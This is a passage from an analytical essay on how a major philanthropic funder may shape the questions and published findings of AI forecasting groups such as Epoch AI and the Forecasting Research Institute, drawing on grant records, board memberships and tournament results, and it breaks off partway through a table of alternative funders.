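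A departing donor can make an exit grant, a final payment that gives the group time to find other support or close in an orderly way. Open Philanthropy went further when it stopped running its criminal justice programme in 2021, giving the departing staff $50 million to start an independent organisation that would continue the grantmaking. An endowment would be more generous still, because its investment income could fund a group permanently. Moskovitz once proposed endowing an independent grantmaker, but his staff objected, and he later agreed with them. An endowment would also be expensive at Epoch's present size. If a group can safely spend about 4% of its investments each year, it needs $125 million to support a $5 million budget.

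## Does the funder shape what the groups study?

The funder has had four ways to affect which questions the forecasting groups study: it chooses which groups get enough money to grow, pays for named projects, uses the results for its own decisions, and has current or former staff on the groups' boards. Grant records document the money fairly well but show little of what the funder and the groups discussed before the groups applied.

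### Choosing which groups grow

Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting* describes a programme meant to produce good forecasts on questions that matter to high-stakes decisions, especially decisions about existential and global catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy also hoped to fund tournaments on questions "informing work in our other focus areas". Forecasting AI progress fits that description almost perfectly, so a group that does it would have had an easier case for funding than one that wanted to forecast crop yields.

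Tereick's *New Open Philanthropy Grantmaking Program* (2024), the forum version of the launch announcement, said the funder was interested in forecasting for both halves of its giving, global health and wellbeing as well as catastrophic risks. But the forecasting team belonged to the catastrophic-risk half and had worked more closely with it. One reader suggested forecasting which new drugs would prove safe and effective, which could help scientists, donors and regulators. The largest awards went to FRI, Metaculus and ARLIS, the Maryland laboratory that works for intelligence agencies.

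Open Philanthropy counted 31 forecasting grants worth more than $44 million. FRI's two main awards, the three platform grants to Metaculus and about $8 million for two ARLIS platforms come to $35.6 million. If the $44 million includes all these grants, those three organisations received roughly four-fifths of it.

The criteria for the Forecasting Fund's last call help explain why established groups do well. Coefficient Giving considered how likely a project was to succeed and how much it could improve important decisions. Applicants could cite technical training, a popular product, academic publications or experience as forecasters. Having worked with senior decision-makers also helped, and companies and individuals were held to a higher standard than nonprofits. These criteria are sensible, and the funder explicitly encouraged people without academic credentials. But an established nonprofit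 already has most of these qualifications, partly because earlier grants paid for the work it can now show.

In the debate under *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, the Swift Centre forecaster accused the funder of favouring established groups and said that nobody funds mechanism design (the design of rules and incentives that help groups make good decisions) or work on how large institutions reason. The forecaster also thought Metaculus had received a lot of money without clearly changing much.

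The funding is concentrated, but that alone doesn't prove that the funder favours big organisations. Software platforms cost more than small experiments, so they would take a large share of the budget even if the funder had no such preference. Showing a bias would require knowing which good small projects the funder turned down, and it doesn't publish its rejections.

Critics may also have influenced the funder. Eli Lifland, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, commented under the launch announcement that the platforms seemed to have achieved little in public for what they cost. Lifland was most excited about AI products for forecasting and better reasoning, and gave the start-up FutureSearch as an example. In its last call, the Forecasting Fund asked for tools of this kind and also mentioned FutureSearch. But AI models had improved so much in the meantime that the funder could easily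 have had the idea without Lifland.

### Grants for named work

The funder tied four of its grants to Epoch to specific purposes: $2.74 million for a public data-centre tracker, $600,000 for computing, $70,000 for improvements to FrontierMath and $188,558 for "worldview investigations". Together these make up 7.5% of what it has given Epoch. The other 92.5% is general support, assuming this includes two grants for which Epoch gives no purpose.

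The table sorts the funder's known awards to all four groups. General support leaves a group more choice than a grant for a broad programme of work, such as a forecasting platform, which in turn leaves more choice than a grant for one survey.

| Group | General support | Broad programme | Named item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | $44.2 million (92%) | None | $3.6 million (8%) |
| FRI | $10.1 million (57%) | $6.3 million (35%) | $1.4 million (8%) |
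| Metaculus | None | $11.3 million (95%) | $0.6 million (5%) |
| AI Impacts | $1.2 million (77%) | None | $0.3 million (23%) |

FRI's row in the table depends on whether one classifies the $10.1 million grant by its title or its description. Open Philanthropy called it general support but described it as money for projects that advance the science of forecasting and make it more relevant to policy. That covers nearly everything FRI does, so the description may not restrict the grant at all. Open Philanthropy was more specific about the $6.3 million from 2022, which was for a new platform and tests of forecasting techniques. If both count as project money, the funder has given FRI almost no general support apart from the $75,000 prize for its 2022 tournament, which the table leaves out.

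The named projects at FRI are closer to Open Philanthropy's own concerns. Open Philanthropy paid $1.07 million for the panel of AI experts, who forecast AI's capabilities, adoption and economic effects. It also lists $150,000 to bring together forecasters who disagree about AI risk, $100,000 for the benchmark of language models, and $60,000 for a study of accuracy in large forecasting competitions, the only one of the four that isn't specifically about AI.

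The platform grants to Metaculus did little to determine its topics, because they paid for a site where many people and organisations can propose questions. The 2019 contract for machine learning forecasts and the later tournament money did influence the topics.

AI Impacts had the largest share of its money tied to one item, the $345,000 survey of AI researchers. It had run a similar survey the year before, so the funder was paying for something the group already did. But the survey outlasted most of AI Impacts' wider research, which had no grant of its own. A donor can affect a group's agenda in this way without proposing anything new, because a group that runs short of money keeps the work that somebody has paid for.

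The funder does not appear to have chosen the topic of Epoch AI's data-centre tracker, the largest named item. Epoch launched a database of frontier data centres in 2025, using satellite images and building permits. In January 2026 it publicly told potential donors that a large gift could extend its satellite tracking to China and other countries, and the funder's grant came two months later.

A funder can still affect what a group studies by choosing which of the group's own proposals to fund. Epoch had also offered to develop new benchmarks, test open models more consistently and map the supply chain for AI chips. The funder has since given it money for computing, which might pay for some of the tests, but has made no grant specifically for the supply chain work.

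Almost all of this tied money is recent. Before 2026 it came to about $259,000, or 1.2% of what the funder had given Epoch. From January to September 2026, the only grants Epoch lists from the funder were for the tracker and computing. In October the funder gave Epoch a general support grant, without which the earlier 2026 grants would have looked like a move towards tighter control.

Companies had a more visible influence than the funder on Epoch's best-known work from 2025. OpenAI commissioned the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Google DeepMind commissioned a report on AI in 2030 and a paper, known as "Rosetta Stone", on comparing models evaluated on different tests. Epoch built its capabilities index partly with the method in that paper. Berger, a grantmaker, later cited the index when he explained why he expected rapid AI progress.

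The funder's general support still mattered because it paid for most of the staff and databases that made Epoch worth hiring. Epoch tries to charge clients at least as much as industry consultants would, so that its donors don't subsidise AI companies.

A grant's label can overstate or understate the funder's influence on research. If Epoch would have expanded the tracker anyway, the $2.74 million freed other money for other research, and the restriction changed nothing. General support can influence a group's choices more than it appears to, because the group will want another grant later. Epoch received its main grants in April of three successive years. Its staff could have chosen topics each winter with the next decision in mind, and grant records would not show it.

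### The funder as a user of forecasts

Luke Muehlhauser, Coefficient Giving's managing director for AI governance and policy, told Epoch AI that the funder's strategy for AI grants depends heavily on AI timelines. He said Epoch's reports had often supplied the numbers he and his colleagues used as they updated their analysis of timelines.

Epoch printed his remark among its testimonials, in a report that also asked for $3 million in donations. The remark is good evidence that the funder finds the work useful, though Epoch had an obvious reason to display it. The same page has testimonials from a Google DeepMind researcher, who uses the "Rosetta Stone" method to understand the company's internal models, and from Lifland, who took a rate of software progress from the capabilities index for a new timelines model. So several kinds of reader want the same numbers, and Epoch would have had reason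 to produce them even if the funder had no use for them.

A donor that relies on a group's data has good reason to want it accurate, but less reason to pay for data that would never affect a grant. For example, a study of chip supply is more likely to change an estimate of AI timelines than an equally careful study of how small firms in India use chatbots, so the donor has more reason to fund the chip study.

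FRI has also done commissioned research for the funder's grantmaking, though its chief executive did not say in the 2026 forum debate how much, or on what topics. The funder's influence over questions is clearest here, because a client who commissions research normally decides its topic. This influence is also the least worrying, provided that FRI keeps commissioned work separate from the research it chooses itself.

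In another case, FRI influenced the funder. Open Philanthropy's 2023 call for better AI benchmarks drew on FRI's 2022 tournament. Open Philanthropy also cited early evidence from a follow-up project that harder, more realistic tests might change people's minds. It asked for benchmarks in which AI agents attempt consequential tasks from real professions, and eventually awarded $25 million.

That is more than the funder has ever given FRI. The tournament was one reason for the call, but GPT-4 had also just surprised many people, and researchers were already complaining about the old tests. Still, a finding from one small group helped direct a good deal of money to others, which paid for more of the measurements that forecasters use.

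Open Philanthropy also set the boundaries of the subject in the call, excluding tests of a model's ethics or fairness and tests in which a model only answers questions. It excluded expert surveys and forecasting tournaments too, and gave AI Impacts' survey and FRI's tournament as examples. Researchers with broader projects could apply to a companion call for many kinds of research on the real-world effects of language models.

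FRI then received money through the benchmarks call. Ezra Karger of FRI had commented on a draft of the call, which Open Philanthropy used to fund the $100,000 forecasting benchmark, a joint project with Jacob Steinhardt's laboratory. A forecasting test seems only loosely related to a call about agents that carry out tasks, although an agent could search the web before giving a probability. Open Philanthropy may have relaxed its rules for a project that FRI wanted to do, or FRI may have adapted the project to fit the rules. The grant was only 0.4% of the total, so Karger's comments did not secure FRI a large share.

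### Board seats and personal ties

Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson, who wrote Open Philanthropy's best-known reports on AI timelines, have also had the closest links to the groups. While working there in 2020, they investigated its $50,000 grant to AI Impacts. The grant was for general support rather than research for their own reports, and AI Impacts planned to use it to study strategic questions about the risks of advanced AI.

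Davidson advised Epoch at its launch in 2022, while he was still at Open Philanthropy. Epoch received its first grant that year. In 2023, Cotra drafted most of the benchmarks call, and Davidson contributed ideas and looked into possible grants.

Cotra stayed at the funder until late 2025, longer than some accounts of her career suggest. According to METR's *Ajeya Cotra*, she led the funder's technical AI safety programme in 2024 and worked on the strategy for its AI giving in 2025. She was still a senior adviser there on 20 October 2025, when the podcast host Rob Wiblin interviewed her, and her next job was at METR. Davidson, who also left in 2025, now does research at Forethought, a group that studies the effects of advanced AI, and has also worked at the British government's AI Security Institute.

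In January 2026 Epoch's board had four members: its executive director Jaime Sevilla, its head of operations María de la Lama, and two people from outside its staff, Cotra and Davidson. Cotra and Davidson had both worked for the funder until recently, though no board member still did.

The overlap may have been closer for part of 2025. Epoch became independent early that year and needed its own board. If Cotra joined the board at the start, she was a director of Epoch while helping to plan the funder's AI giving, and the funder gave Epoch $8.57 million that year. Epoch hasn't published the date she joined. Its list of donations doesn't name the grantmakers, so she may have had no part in the decisions to fund Epoch.

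Having two former employees on the board doesn't give the funder control of Epoch. If each director has one vote, the two could block a proposal but couldn't pass one against Sevilla and de la Lama. Directors of an American charity also have a legal duty to act in its interest. The greater risk is that nobody on the board comes from outside this circle. A labour economist or a former newspaper editor would be more likely to ask why Epoch spends so much more effort on frontier models than on the people who use ordinary ones.

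The choice of Cotra and Davidson has an innocent explanation. Very few people had built detailed numerical models of AI timelines, and several of them worked at Open Philanthropy. Epoch has also looked beyond Open Philanthropy for advisers. Epoch AI's *We're a team of scientists investigating the future of AI* lists Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, the economist Neil Thompson and the policy researcher Miles Brundage among its advisers.

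Personal ties are harder to trace than board seats, but Open Philanthropy disclosed one in its benchmarks call. The call named METR's tests as an example of the work it wanted to fund. In a footnote, Open Philanthropy explained that METR had begun inside an organisation founded by Paul Christiano, who was married to Cotra, the leader of the call. METR has since paid Epoch for a benchmark of long software projects. Such connections are ordinary in a small field, and readers can take into account the ones they know about.

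### Influence or agreement?

The groups and the funder may have independently found the same questions important. Epoch's founders collected data on training compute as volunteers before the funder gave them anything. FRI held its tournament without a grant for that purpose, although Tetlock had received money to plan one. When the results came out, Schukraft called them the best recent challenge to the funder's view of AI and announced a prize for them, which suggests that the funder was not trying to keep awkward questions off the agenda.

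The AI Futures Project gets most of its known money from Tallinn, yet it studies AI timelines and takeoff speeds, much as the funder's own researchers did. Since a group with a different main donor chose the same topics, the funder's money can't be the only reason others chose them.

The comparison is imperfect, though, because the funder may have influenced the AI Futures Project through its own research without paying for the project's. Lifland's timelines model uses Epoch's index, and the project's staff read the same reports as everyone else in the field, including Cotra's and Davidson's. The Future Fund also relied on those reports, even though its money came from a separate fortune.

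In *What is Epoch?* (2025), Epoch AI's director explained that the group picks projects that help people understand where AI is heading, shares the results publicly and tries to inform important decisions. Before accepting a client, Epoch considers whether the client makes such decisions, whether the work will teach Epoch something, and whether it can publish freely. These criteria are specific enough for outsiders to check against Epoch's list of clients. But they apply to paid partnerships, and the funder is mainly a donor. The preference for partners who make important decisions about AI would also favour a funder that is about to spend more than $1 billion on AI in a year.

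A funder can change what a field studies even if every group in it chooses its questions freely. Suppose ten small groups each study a different question about AI, and a donor gives $5 million each to the two that study timelines. The donor doesn't tell them what to study, and neither group changes its plans. Five years later, the two groups have forty researchers between them, the other eight have closed or work only at weekends, and most of what people read about the future of AI is about timelines.

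The funder seems to have influenced research more by choosing whom to support than by giving instructions. It looked for people who already worked on questions it cared about and gave several of them much more money than anyone else did. It then left most of the detailed choices to them, especially at Epoch. Its influence is therefore easier to see in the makeup of the field than in any group's list of projects.

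### Topics with little money

Epoch has published a list of studies it was ready to start if somebody paid. In January 2026 it offered three, each of which would take about three months:

- whether the cost of running AI models will keep falling as fast as it has
- whether a shortage of training data will slow progress
- how people and firms in different countries, including China and India, are adopting AI.

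The first two would help in estimating timelines, so the gap isn't obviously due to a lack of interest from the funder. Epoch also listed training data and business adoption among its general topics for 2026, which suggests it wanted to study them in more depth than it could otherwise afford. Other donors have paid for subjects of their own. Girish Sastry has funded research on robotics, and Sentinel Bio work on AI models for biology.

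Epoch also planned to give less attention to AI development away from the frontier. This choice makes sense for anyone worried about the most powerful systems, but it is less helpful to a health ministry that wants to know what a cheap model can do on an old computer.

FRI's chief executive said that forecasts are more useful alongside detailed research that sets out the arguments behind them, ideally by several experts who disagree, but that nobody has written this research for most topics. The chief executive also wanted more forecasts of what would happen under different policies, such as how far a particular safeguard would reduce AI-assisted cyberattacks. Both require experts' time, which is harder to buy than more probability estimates.

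Some neglected subjects, such as animal welfare, are unrelated to AI. One participant in the forum debate guessed that less than $2 million a year of the money available for animal welfare went to forecasting. The participant wanted forecasting to get more, arguing that donors tend to be too optimistic about lab-grown meat. FRI and Metaculus could both do this kind of forecasting if a donor asked for it.

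A list of neglected topics can't prove that the funder caused the neglect. Some of these studies may be too difficult, or less valuable than their supporters believe. The application process could provide better evidence. In its last forecasting call, Coefficient Giving told applicants that those who passed the first round could change their proposals in discussion with a grant investigator. If it published the first and final versions, even with the names removed, readers could see which questions came from the researchers and which appeared after they talked to the funder. Publishing the rejected proposals would be just as informative.

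The groups' future choices will also provide some evidence. Epoch's October 2026 grant is large enough to pay for all three of its short studies, and as general support it can be spent on them. If the studies appear in 2027, a lack of money was probably what had prevented them. FRI's choices could provide stronger evidence, because its 2022 tournament covered nuclear war and pandemics as well as AI, and it may have to apply to the funder's AI grantmakers before its current award ends in 2028. If FRI drops nuclear war in the year before it applies, while other researchers still consider the subject important, that will be hard to explain as agreement with the funder.

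## Do the groups publish findings the funder may not welcome?

A group that chooses its own questions can still hesitate to publish answers its funder would dislike. Those answers have changed over time because the funder's staff have changed their minds about AI. In 2020 Cotra's median date for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did, was 2050. By 2022 she had moved it to 2040, and by March 2026 Berger regarded rapid progress as the default path. A forecast of slow progress would have been awkward for the funder throughout this period, and increasingly so.

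A low estimate of the danger from AI would be even less welcome, because that danger is the main reason the funder pays for AI safety work. The funder has no official estimate, but Luke Muehlhauser, who oversees its AI governance grants, gave his personal opinion on the EA Forum in *lukeprog's quick takes*. He has thought since 2010 that if anyone builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) under anything like current conditions, everyone will probably die or lose all power. He is more agnostic after allowing for comparable cases and other people's opinions.

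For the forecasting staff, the unwelcome finding would have been that skilled forecasters are not much use. The AI staff could have accepted that, just as the forecasting staff could have accepted a finding that AI is fairly safe. Reports that AI is advancing faster than forecasters expected suit the AI programme, so they are little evidence of whether a grantee is willing to contradict it.

The funder also asked people to disagree with it. Schukraft (November 2022) wrote in *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that Open Philanthropy wanted to "continually test our arguments about AI". Any grantee who published a challenge after that was doing something the funder had publicly requested.

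### The tournament on catastrophic risks

FRI's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is the best-documented case of a grantee contradicting the funder. The 2022 tournament lasted four months and had 169 participants. Since nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, FRI paid bonuses for persuasive arguments and for accurate predictions of other participants' answers.

The table gives median answers from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* and from *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. A catastrophe here means that more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years.

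| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts' estimate of the risk of extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters' estimate. Of all the threats, the two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe this century.

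The superforecasters' timelines were also awkward for the funder. FRI had asked them to forecast three inputs to Cotra's model, including the price of computing hardware. When FRI put their median answers into the model, the date for transformative AI moved to about 2090, half a century later than the estimate Cotra herself gave that year. When asked directly, the superforecasters gave a 3.75% chance that by 2070 AI would help the world economy grow by more than 15% in a single year, whereas Cotra's model with their inputs implied about 35%.

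Still, these findings might not have worried a grantmaker much. Despite their different estimates, both groups ranked AI among the best places to spend extra money on reducing risk. FRI also pointed out that hardware prices had already fallen outside the range its superforecasters expected, and that Cotra's forecast would prove more accurate than theirs.

Both sides had grounds to criticize the sample. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so the more worried group came partly from the funder's own circles. Among the experts, 51% dropped out before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and those who stayed may have been unusually interested in extinction risk. Question wording also affected estimates in a separate FRI survey of the public, where people put extinction risk about a million times lower when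 they answered in odds instead of percentages. One FRI employee thought this would affect the tournament's participants less, since most experts already had views and superforecasters are used to probabilities.

Other skilled forecasters disagreed with FRI's. Samotsvety, a well-known forecasting team, had put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%. Its question was different from FRI's and only 13 people answered it, but a funder that wanted a more welcome estimate could have cited this one. Open Philanthropy still gave its $75,000 prize to FRI.

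FRI published the results in July 2023, when it was funded mostly by its first large grants from Open Philanthropy and had more than two years of that money left. Publishing therefore put the renewal at risk, but not its immediate funding. Open Philanthropy renewed its support in 2025 with a larger award.

FRI's academic paper, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), was more critical of worried participants than the announcement had been. Four months of paid argument had hardly moved either side, and Karger and colleagues thought this looked more like people searching for evidence to confirm what they already believed than like careful updating. The strongest believers in AI risk gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, where they might soon have been proved wrong. They also overestimated how worried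 everyone else was. Several of the funder's own staff would count as strong believers in AI risk, so these are fairly pointed findings for a grantee to publish.

### FRI marks its own forecasters

By September 2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk tournament*, superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the results AI systems later achieved on four tests, while experts had assigned 24.6%. The worst miss was on the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance.

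This result hurt FRI more than the funder. Tetlock's reputation rests on superforecasters, and they had done worse than the experts on the subject FRI's main donor cares about most. The funder's AI staff had no reason to mind the result, and Berger used it in his letter.

Another part of the same report could be used to argue that a donor should stop paying for human forecasters. Individual participants, including superforecasters, failed to beat two very simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. FRI explained that many of the questions were about rare events, which did not happen, or things that change slowly. Combining the participants' forecasts made them considerably more accurate, but even the combined forecast showed no advantage over extending the trend.

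FRI published this seven months after receiving the largest award in its history. The Forecasting Fund closed six months later. The funder didn't say why, so results like these may have weakened the case for funding forecasting, but FRI kept its money.

Among the participants, accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk. The scores therefore don't show who was right about extinction, and neither sceptics nor worried grantmakers can use them to dismiss the other side's view. The superforecasters' low estimates of the risk, the result that most challenged the funder in 2023, still stand, though their short-term forecasts about AI, including its performance on tests, have since turned out badly.

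### Paying strangers to disagree

Open Philanthropy used its AI Worldviews Contest to ask outsiders for considerations that might change the funder's views on AI timelines and risk (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023, *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*). The judges, who were Open Philanthropy employees, divided the prize money among six essays.

All six argued for conclusions that the funder might be expected to dislike. One of the two $50,000 first-prize winners argued that if investors expected AI to make everyone rich or kill everyone within thirty years, they would see less point in saving, and long-term interest rates would rise. Rates had not risen in that way, so either the markets were wrong or such AI was not close. The other first-prize winner argued that human evolution gives no evidence that an AI system would suddenly become much more capable and escape its training.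 Among the remaining winners, one estimated a less than 1% chance that AI systems would by default learn to deceive their trainers, and another argued that AI trained to imitate people is probably safe.

Under the forum version of Schukraft's announcement, a reader asked how far the contest had changed the funder's mind. Schukraft answered that the funder has no single view, and that the entries had not collectively moved the judges' views "a ton". They had looked for the best challenges, so it was natural that the winners were more sceptical than they were. Another reader then asked which entries, if any, had changed a judge's estimate or clarified a disagreement. That would have been the useful thing to publish, because a donor can pay for criticism and then carry on exactly as before. (It may also have good reasons to carry on, if it had already considered the arguments.)

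Many commenters were more irritated by the quality of the winning essays than by their conclusions. Several thought the interest-rate essay had missed an obvious objection, that most investors had never thought seriously about AI of this kind. An entrant who had written about timelines was disappointed that five of the six prizes went to essays on risk. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, objected to the method of one winning essay, which split an AI catastrophe into stages and treated people's estimates for each stage as independent. He was publicly criticizing work that Open Philanthropy, the source of nearly all of Epoch's donations, had just rewarded. But his objection was technical, and it counted against an essay that played down the risk.

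The contest is of limited value as evidence about the forecasting groups. The entrants were mostly outsiders competing for a single payment, and the rules stated that disagreement could win. A group that will need another grant, by contrast, has to guess how a grantmaker will react a year or two later. The separate prize for FRI is more relevant, because FRI was already a grantee and had not written its report for the contest.

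### Epoch and Mechanize

In its 2022 launch post, Epoch named the funder, Open Philanthropy, first among the organisations it worked closely with. Epoch would have looked like a safe choice if the funder had wanted a group that shared its opinions.

Sevilla has said that he helped start Epoch to get more evidence about AI and its risks, and that he became more sceptical of the risks as he learned more. Other senior staff were more sceptical still. By the spring of 2025, Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's seven founders, and his colleagues Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett had discussed their views at length on podcasts. A listener who heard three of the recordings concluded that they expected AI to transform the economy over a few decades, not a few years, and thought the usual worries about AI were overrated. By the end of one episode, Erdil and Barnett seemed to be laughing at the standard arguments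 for AI risk.

In April 2025 the three left to found Mechanize, a company that builds simulated workplaces where AI systems can practise people's jobs. Its stated aim was "the full automation of the economy". Dyos (2025) reported the angry reaction in *Fortune*, in *A tech founder is getting skewered online after announcing his startup aims*. TechCrunch's report, reposted as *Famed AI researcher launches controversial startup to replace all human workers everywhere* (2025), also described damage to Epoch's reputation and quoted an Epoch director joking about getting "a comms crisis" as a birthday present.

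Epoch shared the founders' announcement and wished them luck. Sevilla, who stayed, then said that on balance he supported faster AI development, partly because some of his older relatives might not live to benefit from slower development. He was not very worried about a violent takeover by AI, though he did worry about AI concentrating power in a few hands. He would refuse to wait a hundred years even if the delay cut the chance that AI turns out badly for the world from 15% to 1%. This opinion is very far from Muehlhauser's. Sevilla stressed that he spoke for himself and that his staff disagreed among themselves. Epoch now states on its funding page that it is neutral on whether AI progress is good, and that some of its projects may speed AI up.

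The funder does not appear to have commented publicly on Mechanize, so its grants are the only evidence of how it reacted. Epoch lists $8.5 million from the funder in April 2025, the month Mechanize launched. The grant would suggest support if the funder approved it after hearing about Mechanize, but outsiders cannot tell whether it did, because the listed dates are unreliable. Good Ventures' *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* dates a grant of $4,132,488 to February 2025, while Epoch lists what must be the same grant, for exactly the same sum, ten months earlier, in April 2024.

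The 2026 grants are clearer evidence, because Coefficient Giving gave Epoch more that year than in all previous years combined. Its staff did not punish Epoch for the departures or for Sevilla's views, whatever they thought of them.

The same figures also support a less flattering reading. Three of Epoch's most outspoken sceptics had left by then, and its new board included two of the funder's former analysts of AI timelines. Epoch may have become a more comfortable grantee without anybody asking it to. The funder also needs Epoch's work. Sevilla's feelings about waiting a century don't change the data in Epoch's database of AI chips, and a grantmaker that relies on the data can tolerate those feelings. Epoch has not yet published, under its own name, a major result that undercuts the case for the funder's AI spending, so the funder's response to such a result is untested.

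Some readers outside this circle do trust Epoch AI to be fair. In a testimonial Epoch collected, a research director at another AI institute reported that people in federal policy circles in Washington see motivated reasoning in much of the debate but don't suspect Epoch of it. Epoch chose which testimonials to print, but this one describes readers who have no reason to please the funder.

The sharpest attacks came from other people in the field. One Mechanize founder complained that a prominent effective altruist had used the words "sellout and traitor". People on the EA Forum discussed whether Epoch should return unspent donations, on the grounds that donors worried about AI had given the money before Epoch's views changed. Forecasters have friends, future employers and smaller donors in that community. Some forecasters may well fear its disapproval more than the funder's, and replacing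 the funder would not reduce that fear.

### Fear of offending the donor

A few people have said that the funder's power makes them careful. Sempere felt freer to speak once he knew that a grant would not be renewed, and the forum reader who agreed with a critic of the forecasting programme worried about damaging their networks. Another person posted an attack on one of Open Philanthropy's biosecurity grants anonymously, saying this was partly for convenience and partly because they would go on working in the same field as the funder.

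A commenter who had spent years in conversation with Open Philanthropy's staff gave one of the more detailed accounts in the replies to Muehlhauser's posts, collected in lukeprog's thread. The commenter accepted that the staff were happy to work with their critics, but the commenter's "honest best guess" was that this was much less true of Good Ventures. In this view, someone who publicly criticised Moskovitz or his foundation could lose a grant that the grantmakers still wanted to make. The commenter also suspected that the staff would judge grants less accurately wherever the people whose money they direct had strong feelings about reputation, because the staff have to stay on good terms with those people.

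That is a guess, as the commenter said, but one exchange in the thread shows how such guesses arise. Muehlhauser had mentioned that his team often recommended right-of-centre policy groups to various donors. A reader noticed that Good Ventures was not among the donors listed and asked whether this was significant. Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI advocacy, and that the boundaries were "somewhat fuzzy". He added that such groups could find money elsewhere and that the shortage was of good proposals. Applicants learned about the limit only because somebody asked. People who know that a donor has limits, but not where they are, may be more cautious than they need to be.

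Muehlhauser's general answer was that the funder had supported hundreds of people who disagreed with it on fundamentals, including on whether AI poses a catastrophic risk at all. He said that it turned down most proposals and that people usually guessed the reasons wrong. A colleague of his also gathered examples of staff and grantees criticising the leading AI companies. Two of the people on the list worked for a news outlet that the funder had never paid, and he corrected the mistake. The list would only help to answer a different charge, that grantees go easy on AI companies, because criticising OpenAI doesn't show that a grantee is willing to criticise Good Ventures.

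These published accounts could understate the problem, since people who are really frightened write nothing, but people whom a funder has turned down also have a motive to blame its politics. None of the accounts comes from someone at Epoch, FRI, Metaculus or AI Impacts who describes changing a forecast.

No documented case has come to light in which the funder asked any of these groups to withhold or soften a forecast, or in which a group did so to please the funder. The nearest thing to a withdrawn publication was innocent. FRI had promised a forum post on what its tournament implied about AI's effects on society over the next decade, but later dropped it from the series without giving a reason. By then it had already released the full report, more than 750 pages long, and the raw data. Outsiders would have no way to know if anybody softened a forecast in FRI's confidential work, which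 includes research that the funder commissioned for its own grantmaking.

### How much one published dissent should count

Readers naturally treat the tournament as proof that FRI is independent. A small calculation shows how far it should move them.

Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that a group publishes freely or that it is guarded. A free group publishes every unwelcome finding it has. A guarded group publishes only half of them and quietly drops the rest. The reader then sees one unwelcome finding in print. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the group is free is

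0.5 × 1 ÷ (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.67

The reader's belief rises from 50% to 67%. That is still far from proof, because guarded groups also publish unwelcome findings, though half as often as unguarded ones.

Whether a group publishes a finding its funder may not welcome depends on how risky it is to publish. Cautious groups will publish nearly all mild disagreements with the funder and withhold most of the risky ones.

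| Kind of finding | Share a guarded group would publish | Belief that the group is free, after seeing one |
|---|---|---|
| Mild disagreement | 90% | 53% |
| Clear challenge to the funder's views | 50% | 67% |
| Finding that could cost the group its next grant | 20% | 83% |

The middle row is more reasonable for the tournament because, by the time FRI published its report, the funder had announced that it would pay for challenges to its views on AI. In 2022 an outsider might have chosen the bottom row. Open Philanthropy welcomed the report, which is to the funder's credit but makes the report weaker evidence that FRI would publish something the funder did not want to read, such as a study showing that one of its favourite AI safety programmes had achieved nothing.

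More examples from the same group add less evidence than they seem to. The 2023 report, the journal article and the 2025 scores all come from one tournament, and once FRI had published the first, it risked less by publishing the others. Treating them as three independent findings from the middle row would raise a reader's belief to 89%, which is too high.

It is harder to interpret a group's publishing nothing unwelcome, because the group may have had nothing unwelcome to report. Suppose the chance that it had something unwelcome to report over a few years is 80%. If it published nothing of the kind, a reader who was 50% confident that the group was free to publish such findings should become 25% confident. But a funder may have chosen the group because its researchers already shared the funder's outlook. If that makes the chance only 20%, the reader's confidence should fall only to 47%.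 Metaculus and AI Impacts have had no public clash with the funder comparable to FRI's, but it would be unfair to conclude that they are hiding something, since they may have had little unwelcome to report.

Even if the groups publish candidly, the funder's choice of which groups grow can narrow the range of published opinions as well as topics. Funding people doesn't fix their opinions permanently, since Sevilla of Epoch changed his after the first grant. But the funder was paying for his job when he changed his mind, and someone who already held his present views in 2022 might have found it harder to get that job funded.

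Readers also can't tell how many findings a group left out. A group that published all seven of its unwelcome findings looks the same as one that published seven out of ten. The tournament is much better protected against such omissions than most research, because FRI fixed the questions before anyone knew the answers and then released the forecasts. If FRI had left the mathematics Olympiad out of its 2025 results, anyone with the original list of questions could have noticed.

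No such list exists for the question of whether forecasting does any good. In the debate under *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, FRI's chief executive found most attempts to measure the effects of think tanks and public research disappointing, and wanted FRI to do better. A group whose income depends on the answer would take some risk if it fixed the measures for an evaluation in advance and promised to publish whatever it found.

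The next large batch of tournament questions will be resolved in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book on the dangers of superintelligence, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he has, FRI will have to report another large error by the forecasters it is best known for. Otherwise, it will have to tell whoever funds it then that the superforecasters' doubts about early AGI, at least, were justified.

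## Are there other payers, and how separate are they?

Forecasting groups have more donors to approach now than they had in 2022. Longview Philanthropy, which advises rich donors and recommends grants to them, directed over $60 million in 2025. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, had not yet started giving in this area in 2022. The table gives rough totals for the main alternatives. These cover only giving related to AI safety, except for SFF's, which cover all its grants.

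| Payer | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Has given to Epoch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Not listed |
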